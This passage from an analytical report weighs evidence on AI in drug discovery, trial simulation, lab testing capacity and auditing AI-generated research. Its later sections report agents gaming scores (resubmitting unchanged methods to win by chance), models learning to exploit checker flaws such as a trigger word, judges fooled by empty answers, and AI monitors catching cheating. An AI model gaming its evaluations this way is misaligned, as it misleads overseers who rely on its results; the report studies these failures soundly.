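The phase 1 result is stronger, since 21 successes out of 24 are consistent with a true success rate of 69% to 96%. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* puts the historical rate at 40% to 65%, which is below that range. The FDA's figure of 70% is just inside it, so whether the result is an improvement depends on which figure is used for comparison.

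AI companies may also have chosen easier problems. The same review cites an argument by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where a drug is less likely to be unsafe or behave unexpectedly in the body. This is confounding again, because the choice of problem could explain the high phase 1 success rate even if AI contributed nothing. But well-understood biology should also help in phase 2, so a phase 2 rate that looks ordinary is a little disappointing.

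Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, describes a better comparison by the IQVIA Institute, the research arm of a company that runs trials and sells data to the drug industry. The institute compared small companies' AI programmes with other programmes at companies of the same kind and size. Over the most recent three years, 75% of the AI programmes succeeded in phase 1, which Roland calls a substantial advantage. In phase 2 they did about as well as the others, and too few had completed phase 3 to compare.

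Roland points out that if AI merely helped companies get doomed drugs through phase 1, those drugs would fail in phase 2 and lower the success rate there. That hasn't happened, so the phase 1 gain probably has some value. However, IQVIA's analysts included only programmes they had confirmed used AI, so their sample was fairly small. Comparing similar companies also doesn't solve the problem Bender and colleagues raised, because companies of the same size can choose targets that differ greatly in difficulty.

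PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a more optimistic figure. It reports that 45% of phase 2 drugs from AI-native biotechs advance, compared with 29% across the industry, but notes that the clinical data are limited. If the 45% came from fewer than 31 drugs, the gap could plausibly be due to chance. The comparison is also less fair than IQVIA's, because it compares a small group of specialised companies with everyone else. Until someone publishes the list of drugs behind the 45%, IQVIA's finding of no clear phase 2 difference deserves more weight.

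All these counts depend on definitions. Jayatunga's count included vaccines, old drugs that AI had matched to new diseases, and ordinary compounds aimed at targets that AI had found. It also started from a list of companies, so it could miss a drug that a traditional company had designed with AI. Someone could raise or lower the success rate by choosing whether to include zasocitinib.

"Success" is also a flexible term. It usually means that a drug moved on to the next phase, which is partly a business decision. A company with plenty of money and only one drug has good reason to continue after a weak result. Rentosertib moved on to phase 3 after a trial whose results were consistent with no effect on lung capacity. Development of DSP-1181 stopped even though a trial had found it safe.

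A phase 1 trial can provide less evidence than readers might expect. In December 2026, Geekweek's *AI stworzyła lek przeciwbólowy. Prezes przetestował go na sobie* reported that Insilico had given an AI-designed painkiller, ISM9528, to a person for the first time. The only volunteer in the phase 1 study was the company's founder and chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, who took three different doses. The test gave useful information about how long the drug stays in the blood, but a drug that one person takes without serious harm could still seriously harm most people.

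A higher success rate in phase 1 helps patients less than a higher rate in phase 2. Using the FDA's figures for the other phases, raising phase 1 success from 70% to 87% would increase the share of drugs that pass all three phases from about 6% to 8%. Doubling phase 2 success instead would increase it to nearly 13%.

It will take years to learn whether AI raises the success rate of drugs in phase 2 trials. Detecting a rise from 29% to 45% with 80% power would require phase 2 results from about 67 drugs. According to CNA, researchers had identified 129 AI-enabled candidates at 69 companies by March 2026, up from around 117 eight months earlier, and most were still at an early stage. Waqas Haque, an oncologist who helped compile the list, doubts that regulators will approve such drugs any faster, because human trials and reviews take as long as before.

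### Simulated trials

If a computer could predict the results of trials, companies could skip those that would fail. BioinvestGPT, a start-up in Copenhagen, uses DNA data to create virtual patients who match a trial's entry criteria, and models how the drug would affect them. In July 2026 it gave Reuters its predictions for several prominent trials. KSL reports that by early October, five out of six had been correct.

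One of BioinvestGPT's correct predictions was that del-desiran, a Novartis drug for a rare muscular dystrophy, would have no significant benefit. Novartis had hoped to sell $5 billion of the drug a year, but in September the trial missed its goal. The incorrect prediction was that pelacarsen, another Novartis drug, would succeed. Pelacarsen lowers levels of a cholesterol-carrying particle in the blood, but it did not reduce the risk of major heart attacks and strokes.

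These predictions were blind, because Reuters had them before the results came out, but six is a very small number. Tossing a coin for each trial would get at least five right about 11% of the time. If ten companies all guessed this way, the chance that at least one would do that well is about 69%. BioinvestGPT's five correct predictions out of six are consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from 44% to 97%. Its prediction for another drug, AstraZeneca and Ionis's Wainua, was "a weak clinical benefit", so someone also had to decide what result would count as weak.

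Predicting better than a coin toss would not show much skill, because about two-thirds of drugs fail in phase 2, so a forecaster who always predicts failure will be right about two-thirds of the time. BioinvestGPT has also predicted that zasocitinib will fail in phase 2 trials for two bowel diseases and that Biogen's litifilimab will fail in two phase 3 trials for lupus. Diana Gallagher of Biogen noted that regulators have approved only two biologic drugs for lupus, so a program that learns from past trials may tend to predict failure. Even if all four predictions come true, they will be weaker evidence than the prediction about del-desiran. It would take about 30 varied predictions to have a good chance of distinguishing a program that is right 75% of the time from a coin toss.

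After the pelacarsen result, BioinvestGPT's co-founder Bragi Lovetrue said that the simulation had ignored inherited differences in the size of the particle. That may be right, but he came to this explanation after seeing the trial result. Testing it requires correcting the simulation and seeing whether it does better on new trials.

Suppose a simulation is right five times out of six, both for drugs that work and for drugs that don't. Of 300 drugs about to enter phase 2, perhaps 100 work. The simulation would reject about 167 of the 200 that don't, along with 17 of the 100 that do. A company that can afford only a few trials would gladly accept losing those 17, but patients with no other treatment might not if one of the 17 was for their disease.

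Francisco Beca, chief medical officer of QuantHealth, another simulation company, asks whether it is still ethical to put patients through a trial that will probably fail. He expects the answer to be no within about three years. But most phase 2 trials already test drugs that will probably fail, and nearly all the drugs doctors now prescribe were once likely to fail. If companies skip the trials that a simulation predicts will fail, they won't find out which of those predictions were wrong.

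## Hypothesis generation compared with the capacity to test

A drug company that uses a simulation to decide which trials to skip is rationing its tests. Other scientists may soon have to do the same. In July 2026, Google DeepMind argued that AI agents make ideas abundant and fairly cheap, while tests remain slow and costly. In a later paper from the same company, *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect the cost of one more hypothesis to approach zero, but the cost of testing it to hardly change without major investment in laboratories. DeBardeleben (2026), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, calls this change the "scarcity inversion" in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*. These papers mostly offer arguments rather than measurements, but other work provides some of the rates.

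### How fast ideas and tests arrive

Bisht and colleagues collected 12,240 hypotheses for the comparison of 12 models described earlier. At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, a system that combines logical rules with a language model helped produce 1,933 candidate hypotheses about yeast and 16 amino acids. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them*, the laboratory then tested five of the amino acids. As a rough guide, a complete data analysis by one of Miao's agents cost $1.68, so a hypothesis probably costs a few dollars at most.

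Testing rates vary much more. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports the largest number of tests in the table below. In that study, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to robots at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat describes PoLARIS, a robotic laboratory that adjusts recipes for bright nanocrystals.

| Test | Amount | Rate or duration |
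|---|---|---|
| Mixtures for making protein (Ginkgo) | 36,000 in six months | About 1,400 a week |
| Nanocrystal recipes (PoLARIS) | 120 in 12 hours | 10 an hour |
| Inorganic compounds (A-Lab) | 58 attempted in 17 days | About 24 a week |
| Repeated cancer biology experiments | 50 completed | Nearly four years per paper |
| Phase 3 trial of rentosertib | 320 patients planned | About three years |

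Costs differ just as widely. The best earlier recipe for Ginkgo's kind of mixture costs $1,676 a litre, so the ingredients for one reaction of 20 millionths of a litre cost about 3 cents. The Brazilian replications cost up to $2,000 each, excluding many salaries. Tomašev and colleagues cite an estimate of $2.6 billion for bringing one new drug to market. Whether researchers can test hypotheses as fast as they are generated therefore depends on the field. In an afternoon, a chemist with a robot can try every recipe an AI system suggests, while a lung specialist may see only a few large trials finish in a decade.

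### If finding the idea takes 5% of a project

Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, supposes that reading the literature and forming a hypothesis take 5% of a research project. If that share is f and AI does the work s times faster, then

new duration / old duration = (1 − f) + f/s.

Engineers call this Amdahl's law. If part of a four-year project takes 5% of the time, that part takes about ten weeks. Making it a hundred times faster saves about ten weeks, and making it instant saves hardly any more.

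The 5% is only an illustration, but the cancer replication project measured how it spent its time, though it started from other people's ideas. Laboratory work took 90 of the average 197 weeks, so doubling the speed of that work would have saved 45 weeks.

Amdahl's law also assumes a fixed number of tests. Suppose each attempt takes one week of thinking and 19 weeks of testing, and one idea in ten works. A laboratory that tries ideas one after another will need 200 weeks on average to find one that works. With instant ideas, it will need 190. If the ideas still take a week each but are twice as likely to work, it will need 100. An AI system can therefore save far more time by proposing better ideas than by proposing them faster.

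Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, works out a limit to this gain. In his model, a researcher picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random from a pool in which a share r are productive. The chance of a productive pick is

β + (1 − β)r.

If one hypothesis in ten is productive, a researcher with β = 0.9 succeeds on 91% of picks and one with β = 0.1 on 19%, so the better chooser is 4.8 times as fast. As productive hypotheses become rarer, this ratio approaches 9, the ratio of the two β's. Even a perfect chooser has to wait for results. In Luuk's simulations, it took 9.4 units of time to finish when each test took one unit, and 902 when each took 100. But his simulated researcher runs one test at a time, while a laboratory with enough robots can run tests in parallel.

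### Five tests for a hundred hypotheses

Suppose 100 hypotheses arrive each week, 10 of them are true, and a laboratory can test five a week. If it picks at random, it will test one true hypothesis every two weeks on average. If it can perfectly rank the hypotheses by how likely they are to be true, all five it tests each week will be true.

A moderately informative ranking falls between the two. Suppose each hypothesis gets a score, and true hypotheses score one standard deviation higher on average than false ones. Ranking by score then puts a random true hypothesis above a random false one 76% of the time, which is about as well as SCORE's forecasters ranked published claims. The table gives the average number of true hypotheses tested each week if one in ten hypotheses is true.

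| Ranking | 100 hypotheses, 5 tests | 100 hypotheses, 10 tests | 1,000 hypotheses, 5 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Moderately informative | 2.0 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Perfect | 5.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |

With the moderate ranking, doubling the number of tests helps slightly more than generating ten times as many hypotheses. The figures in the last column hold only if the extra hypotheses are as likely to be true as the original 100. If all 900 extra hypotheses are false, the moderate ranking finds only about 0.5 true hypotheses a week, which is no better than picking at random from the original 100.

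In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI agents could rank the conditions of laboratory experiments by outcome, for example 13 versions of a chemical reaction by yield. The agents had the experimental plans, up to eight hours, a web connection and a powerful processor. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0. On 100 tasks from published papers, the best of 13 agent set-ups scored 0.478 and the worst 0.227. If outcomes follow a bell curve and a "true" hypothesis is one in the top tenth, the best set-up would find about two true hypotheses in five tests, and the worst about one.

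Tu and colleagues left out easy trends and picked tasks partly for their difficulty, so agents may do better on ordinary screens. On 16 other tasks, taken from unpublished experiments that no agent could have looked up, 12 of the 13 set-ups beat chance. However, the agents' rankings agreed with each other (0.52) more than with the measurements (0.33). Giving one model almost five times as much thinking time didn't improve its score.

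Rankings can be much better where laboratories have already tested many similar candidates. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Budget-Sensitive Discovery Scoring*, used records of 41,127 compounds screened against HIV, of which 3.5% were active. A standard machine-learning program trained on most of the compounds chose 50 from the rest, and 96% of those were active. Random choice would have found about two active compounds. Basu and Chakraborty also tried 28 ways of using a language model, and none improved on this program. For a new kind of hypothesis, there are no such records to train a program on.

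Asking a language model to judge proposals seems less reliable. In the Ginkgo experiment, a second model scored GPT-5's designs in the role of a senior scientist, but the best mixtures came from designs with both high and low scores. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) asked models to find the one published hypothesis among 16 candidates. DeBardeleben notes that a score based on the model's confidence did better than a model prompted to act as judge, but was still far from reliable. Training may help. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained to predict which of two ideas would do better on a benchmark could outperform much larger ones.

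A laboratory can check its own ranking with little extra testing. A reader commenting on Blekhman's essay suggests including two or three low-ranked candidates alongside the top ones in each of several screens. If the low-ranked candidates succeed just as often, the ranking isn't worth using.

### Choosing the test as well as the hypothesis

The likeliest hypothesis isn't always the best one to test, because the answer may be nearly certain already or the test may be expensive. One alternative is to look for the most expected information per dollar. If a hypothesis has probability p of being true, the uncertainty about it, in bits, is

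H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

The uncertainty about whether a hypothesis is true, measured as entropy, is 1 bit when its probability is 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. A test that always gives the right answer removes all of this uncertainty. If such a test costs $1,000 for a 50% hypothesis, it yields 1 bit per $1,000, while a $100 test of a 10% hypothesis yields 4.7 bits per $1,000. The robot Adam used a similar approach to choose its yeast experiments.

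The rule depends on trustworthy probabilities. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) gave models real biological hypotheses and increasing amounts of evidence. The models could often distinguish more likely hypotheses from less likely ones, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated. An estimate of 50% when the real chance is 1% overstates the value of the test twelvefold.

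The rule also leaves out how much the answer matters. DeBardeleben points out that a test for a rare but serious danger may be worth running even if it yields little information. He would also reserve some laboratory time for experiments that could overturn a program's basic assumptions, because a hundred proposals can each look sensible yet all rest on the same mistake.

Another approach is to screen the hypotheses with a surrogate measure first. Suppose a full test costs $10,000 and the budget is $50,000, enough for five of the 100 hypotheses. If the laboratory first spends $10,000 to run a $100 assay on each hypothesis, and the assay passes 80% of true ones and 20% of false ones, then 8 true and 18 false hypotheses will pass. The remaining $40,000 pays for full tests of four of these, which, if picked at random, will include 1.2 true hypotheses on average, compared with 0.5 without the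 assay. But if the assay is unrelated to the outcome that matters, the average drops to 0.4, which is lower than without the assay.

The Ginkgo experiment shows how a surrogate can mislead. The robots mixed the ingredients in plates with 384 tiny wells, and Smith and colleagues retested the most promising mixtures by hand in small tubes. Of the six best mixtures, the one that made protein most cheaply in tubes, at $422 a gram, had the lowest yield in the plates. The one with the highest yield in the plates cost $466 a gram in tubes, ranking fifth on cost. The tubes probably let in more oxygen, which may explain the difference. Choosing by plate yield would have raised the cost per gram by only 10%, but all six mixtures had already passed a screen in the plates, so comparing them reveals little about how well the plates separate good mixtures from bad ones. The problem was far more serious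 with pelacarsen, which lowered a particle in the blood but did not prevent heart attacks.

Computer simulation can be an even cheaper filter. Tomašev and colleagues recommend using it to filter but not to replace experiments, partly because AI agents are good at finding solutions that exploit flaws in a simulation. Similarly, programs that predict protein structures can pass candidates that don't work. In *Scaling Science*, Ding (2026) describes a protein design study in which a substantial share of the candidates that passed screening with AlphaFold 3 failed in the laboratory. Ding proposes choosing the candidate and the test together, based on scientific value, reliability and cost, and using each measurement to correct the program that made the prediction.

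### What automated laboratories have achieved

The Ginkgo experiment used mixtures containing the machinery of broken-up bacteria, which makes protein from added DNA without living cells. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, robots prepared and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. After six rounds, the protein cost $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 with the best earlier recipe. Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental flaws. In one, a unit conversion error left nothing but two sugars in the wells.

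The comparison has some weaknesses. The $698 comes from another laboratory's published figures. The largest improvement came in the fourth round, just after the researchers had improved the DNA and the bacterial extract themselves and given GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper with the earlier recipe. To find out how much GPT-5 contributed, they could have an ordinary optimisation program choose mixtures for the same robots.

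All the optimisation also used a single fluorescent protein that is easy to measure. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the best mixtures on 12 other proteins, only six reached a level visible in a standard test. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result may not carry over to other proteins and that people still had to improve the procedures and handle the ingredients.

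Other automated laboratories have similar limits. R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop* describes a system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) that turns a scientist's request into robot instructions. The robot could carry out only two of the five test experiments in full. In R&D World's *Benchling bets lab automation can ground AI co-scientists in the physical world*, Ashu Singhal, president of the laboratory software company Benchling, divides experiments into rough thirds. He says laboratories should automate the first and send the second to contractors, but the last consists of one-off experiments that may never repay the cost of automation. This is a vendor's estimate, but a vendor would have more reason to overstate the share worth automating than to understate it.

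### Delays that money can and can't remove

A laboratory with more money can buy robots, hire technicians and shorten queues. Ginkgo's reactions normally incubated for 20 hours, but sometimes for up to 30 when its laboratory was busy. If all the plates in a round had incubated at once, the six rounds would have needed only five days of incubation. More money or better planning could have shortened the rest of the six months, which included preparing ingredients and waiting for machines.

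Institutions cause other delays. Blekhman says that a grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award, and that approvals for work with animals, patients or private data take many more months. He describes Capable, a San Francisco start-up that says it can go from designing a drug to having experimental data in 24 hours. AI drug design is only one of the six parts of its platform. To save time, the company built its own mouse facility, got its procedures approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby.

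Biological experiments take a minimum amount of time that more money can't reduce. For example, researchers studying some diseases of old age in mice learn nothing useful until the mice have grown old. Bob Runkle, who directs robotics at PNNL, wants the pace of discovery there to be limited only by the process under study, but experiments on ageing mice would still be slow.

Enrolling more patients shortens some clinical trials but not others. If investigators count deaths, twice as many patients will produce the same number of deaths in about half the time. But if a drug takes three years to affect memory, a one-year trial will miss the effect however many people enrol. The supply of patients is also limited, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI could make this shortage worse by finding treatments for ever narrower groups. If a drug suits one patient in ten, the same hospitals will need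 about ten times as long to fill the trial.

### Will physical tests limit progress?

Those who expect tests to limit progress can point to the history of drug development. Tomašev and colleagues cite research showing that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years, even as companies got much better at designing molecules by computer and screening them in bulk. One reason is that each new drug has to improve on a growing number of old ones. This is good evidence that faster early research doesn't automatically make medicine cheaper, although the trend predates AI agents.

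The other side expects AI to reduce the number of tests that scientists need. Its best evidence on choosing experiments shows a modest gain. In a crystal-making study that Bisht and colleagues also cite, a program trained partly on failed experiments chose conditions that worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for human experts. That reduces the average number of attempts per success by about 12%, from 1.28 to 1.12. The reduction could be much larger where most attempts fail, as in drug discovery, but nobody has shown this for drugs in patients.

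The evidence for running experiments in parallel is stronger. Ding cites one project that measured the stability of proteins about 776,000 times under the same conditions, and another that probed about two million RNA sequences. These datasets can improve the models used to choose later experiments. Some tests also become much cheaper. The cost of reading a human genome, for example, has fallen by several orders of magnitude.

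Albergotti (2026), in *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, expects robots to work around the clock and industrialise trial and error. AZoM's *Smart Laboratories Use Autonomous Technology to Uncover New Scientific Material* says that robotic laboratories at Argonne National Laboratory could speed up discovery tens to hundreds of times. Both are forecasts. Running a thousand experiments at once produces a thousand times as many results, but it speeds up discovery that much only if all the experiments are worth running and none has to wait for another's result.

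DeBardeleben raises an objection to his own argument: AI that reasons well should also make tests easier to choose and interpret. He replies that reasoning cannot supply a measurement nobody has made. That is right, but scientists may not need every measurement. Most biologists who look up a protein structure in AlphaFold's database never measure it themselves. They can rely on the predicted structure because thousands of laboratories had already measured other proteins and CASP had tested AlphaFold's predictions. There is no comparable record for predicting whether a new drug will slow lung scarring, so testing is likely to limit progress there for much longer.

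### Paying for more tests

Google DeepMind wants governments to expand existing laboratories, rent out bench space and machine time, and build shared automated laboratories. The company sells AI tools for science and would benefit from this, but it is also paying for some tests itself. It has a laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London and funds independent scientists to test ideas from its agents.

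It also lists public investments already under way. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network of automated laboratories. The US government's Genesis Mission will connect the Department of Energy's laboratories with universities and AI companies. Britain has the £81 million Materials Innovation Factory.

If none of the $100 million went on buildings or robots, it could pay for about 50,000 experiments at $2,000 each, or 4% of the cost of one new drug. That much money can make a real difference in chemistry and cell biology but hardly any in clinical trials. Blekhman would rather start with cheaper changes. He argues that deciding grants within four weeks would save researchers years, while analysing a dataset ten times faster saves them very little.

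## Judging an AI system's research when few claims can be tested

Suppose a health agency receives 500 empirical claims from an AI system and can test only 20. Such volumes are already realistic. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called FARS that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. The agency's staff may know less about the subject than the system does, so they can't reliably sort the claims by reading them. They can still run experiments, because they can see whether a drug lowered blood pressure without understanding why the system expected it to, but 20 results are not much evidence about 500 claims.

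### An audit of 20 claims

Suppose 70% of the claims are true, though the agency doesn't know this, and its tests have 80% power and a 5% false positive rate. The staff pick 20 claims at random, because a developer who chose them would choose the safest ones. On average, 56% of the tested claims will be true and pass, and another 1.5% will be false and pass, for a total of 57.5%, or 11 to 12 of the 20.

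The pass rate is lower than the share of true claims because the tests miss a fifth of the true ones. The agency can correct for this:

share of true claims = (pass rate − false positive rate) / (power − false positive rate).

At a pass rate of 57.5%, the formula gives 0.525/0.75, or 70%. If 12 of the 20 pass, the estimate is 73%, and if 11 pass, it is 67%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is using an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. People who use such graders usually report the raw pass rate without a margin of error, according to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

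With only 20 tests, the margin of error is large. The pass rate is uncertain by about 22 percentage points either way. Dividing that by 0.75 gives the margin for the share of claims that are true, so the agency would conclude that 70% are true, give or take 29 points. The table gives the margin for other audits of the same system, assuming a false positive rate of 5% except where the tests are perfect.

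| Number of tests | Perfect tests | 80% power | 30% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±20 points | ±29 points | ±73 points |
| 200 | ±6 points | ±9 points | ±23 points |
| 2,000 | ±2 points | ±3 points | ±7 points |

Weak tests make the corrected estimate much less precise because the correction divides by J, the test's power minus its false positive rate, which is small for a weak test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance of the corrected estimate grows as 1/J².

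The table also assumes that the agency knows how good its tests are. If the power is really 60% and the staff believe it is 80%, they will estimate that 51% of the claims are true when 70% are, however many tests they run. They could measure the power by mixing in claims known to be true or false. But with 20 of each, uncertainty about the error rates widens the margin on 200 tests from 9 points to about 19. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) has a real example, in which a corrected difference between two sets of model answers could have been anywhere from −15 to +20 points. The known claims also need to resemble the new ones. Textbook effects are often large and easy to detect, so they would make the tests look more powerful than they are.

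### What the audit says about one claim

A claim that passes its test has a 97% chance of being true, and one that fails has a 33% chance. Each of the 480 untested claims still has a 70% chance of being true, so about 144 of them are false, and nobody knows which. If a treatment plan depends on five untested claims whose errors are independent, the chance that all five are true is only 17%. The audit is therefore useful to someone deciding whether to keep using the system, but much less useful to a doctor who has to act on one of its claims.

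A random sample is also likely to miss rare errors. If five of the 500 claims would kill patients who relied on them, there is an 81% chance that the 20 tests include none of the five. The agency should therefore test the claims with the most serious consequences separately, whatever the random sample shows.

Checks that take less work than experiments can remove some bad claims first. For instance, the staff could rerun every analysis if the developer released enough material. Ding and colleagues found that developers had released the code for 83% of 24 research systems, but had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. Rerunning the code would still not reveal that an agent had picked one analysis from many because it gave the desired result.

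Claims from one system can also be wrong for the same reason. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Its example is ten papers by one AI agent, each with evidence that the agent's successor isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. Suppose this claim was 50% likely to be true beforehand and each paper doubles the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability rises to 99.9%. But if all ten rest on one assumption about how such systems behave, and there is a 20% chance that the assumption is false and the papers therefore provide no evidence, the probability is only about 90%. A reader who treated the papers as independent would be badly overconfident, even if every paper were correct given the assumption.

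### Training the system on noisy results

The developer could use the agency's results to train the system. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each question several times, a checker marks the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that passed. The checker's errors then affect what the model learns as well as how people rate it.

Random errors can do little harm. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed their effect mathematically and tested it by corrupting the marks on programming tasks. When J was above zero, the model improved, though more slowly than with perfect marks. When J was zero it learned nothing, and when J was negative it got worse. The agency's tests have a J of 0.75, so random errors alone wouldn't prevent learning. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of such errors. In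 one, a model trained with the marks reversed on 40% of questions scored 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% after training on correct marks. Another model collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

Errors that the model can learn to trigger are much worse. In another experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". Accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker had no such flaw.

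In empirical research, confounding could have the same effect. Suppose the agency tests claims about diet with surveys, and confounded claims always pass. The system's ordinary claims pass 57.5% of the time, so training would favour the confounded ones. After enough training, nearly all of the system's claims could pass despite being false. Training could also favour obvious claims about large effects, which are true but add nothing to what the agency knows.

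Slow tests also make training difficult. If a developer trains a system on 1,000 questions with eight attempts at each, the checker has to mark 8,000 attempts. At one experiment per attempt, a laboratory that can run five experiments a week would need about 31 years. If the claims need clinical trials, the developer will probably have replaced the system before the first result arrives.

Developers are therefore tempted to train on people's opinions of the research instead. Bowkis and colleagues warn that this will leave the errors reviewers are least likely to catch. For example, if reviewers notice 90% of arithmetic mistakes but only 10% of confounded comparisons, training on their approval will mostly remove the arithmetic mistakes. The research will look more careful, and readers will have fewer clues that something is wrong with it.

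AI judges are faster, but answers with no content can fool some of them. Gupta and Joshi report a test in which the answers were single symbols or stock opening phrases. GPT-4o approved about 15% of these and Llama-3-70B about 81%. Newer models may do better. Adding more judges helps less than one might expect, since another study found that nine leading models were worth only about two independent votes. A judge's error rates can also change with the system it is judging. One checker rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model and 17% of those from a stronger one. An agency that measured its checker's error rates on last year's system would therefore have to measure them again on a new one.

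The simplest protection is to keep some test results out of training. If the system's pass rate rises on the results used for training but not in a randomised trial of new claims, the system has probably learned to exploit the test.

### Scoring the system's own predictions

The audit would be more useful if the system gave a probability for each claim. Suppose it accurately assigns 95% to half the claims and 45% to the rest. The average is still 70%, but a doctor now knows which claims to rely on. The agency can evaluate these probabilities with the Brier score, under which exaggerating makes the system's expected score worse.

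Because the tests are noisy, the agency should ask the system for the probability that each claim will pass its test, rather than the probability that it is true. A claim that is 95% likely to be true has a 76% chance of passing, and a claim that is 45% likely to be true has a 39% chance. The system should give its predictions before anyone chooses which claims to test. Otherwise it could be careful only about the claims it knows will be tested.

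Twenty tests are too few to check these predictions well. If ten of the tests fall in the 95% group, about eight should pass. But even if only 70% of the claims in that group were true, eight or more would pass 13% of the time. With 100 tests in the group, the agency could easily tell whether 70% or 95% of the claims were true.

Scoring also can't reveal an error that the system and the test share. If the survey has the same confounding as a false claim, the system can correctly predict that the claim will pass and get an excellent score. This is a reason to have it predict the results of several kinds of test, including expensive ones that the agency will run only occasionally.

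A score for predictions about outcomes decades away, such as the climate in 2080, would come too late to affect how a developer trains a system today. The agency could score predictions for next year instead, but a system can be good at those and bad at long-range ones, because slow processes have little effect within a year. Past questions with known answers are a poor substitute, since the answers may be in the system's training data. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research finished after the training data ends, which avoids this problem but covers only a short period. Predictions about rare disasters are even harder to score. Distinguishing a 1% risk from a 3% risk takes about 300 comparable cases, and for some disasters there may never be that many.

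### Two papers graded by the original authors

AI research is convenient for studying these problems because its experiments are computer programs that finish quickly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

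Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and further money for computing. The agents did all the engineering, including literature reviews and hundreds of experiments, and people stepped in only for logistical problems. The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had tried a few ways for a model to detect that its data had changed, found that they failed, and concluded that no such method would work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

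The agents also had AI systems review their drafts. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, though it was usually milder than the human experts. This is only weak evidence that AI review can filter research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They would need some good papers to measure how often the AI reviewer wrongly rejects one.

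Two papers are a small sample, and no acceptances in two attempts is consistent with a true success rate as high as 84%. The detailed reviews are stronger evidence than the count, and a run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had similar problems. However, the graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Ordinary peer review would have removed that bias but added a lot of noise. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were repeated.

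Kirgis and colleagues also collected forecasts from 12 of their collaborators beforehand. The median forecast was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. The collaborators were less accurate about engineering. Nine of the 11 who answered that question wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

### Methods scored by benchmarks

The same model did much better on problems that could be scored automatically. In a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents running Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in smaller models, such as deception and agreeing with users' false beliefs. Each agent proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a model with it, received scores on several benchmarks (standard sets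 of test questions), and tried again.

The agents tried roughly 150 methods for each problem. If all 150 were equally good, chance would put the best score about 2.6 standard errors above its true value, so the winning methods needed testing on new data. Chen and colleagues used a benchmark that the agents never saw, and the leading method beat the untrained model on it for all ten problems. They then used this benchmark to choose among the leading methods, and tested their choices in simulated conversations not used in the selection. The chosen methods reduced the bad behaviour in almost every comparison and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

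Other checks were meant to catch cheating by the agents. Each agent had to describe its method before seeing the result and could not change the description afterwards. An AI monitor compared the description with the code. A later search of all 1,601 attempts found cheating in 39. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, and one such rerun reached the top three for its problem. The monitor was also Opus 4.8, so it may have missed tricks that that model tends not to notice. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

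The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 human researchers on all seven problems the humans worked on. That comparison favours the agents, because the humans had up to eight hours to write down an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score. So the evidence that the agents are better researchers is much weaker than the evidence that their methods work.

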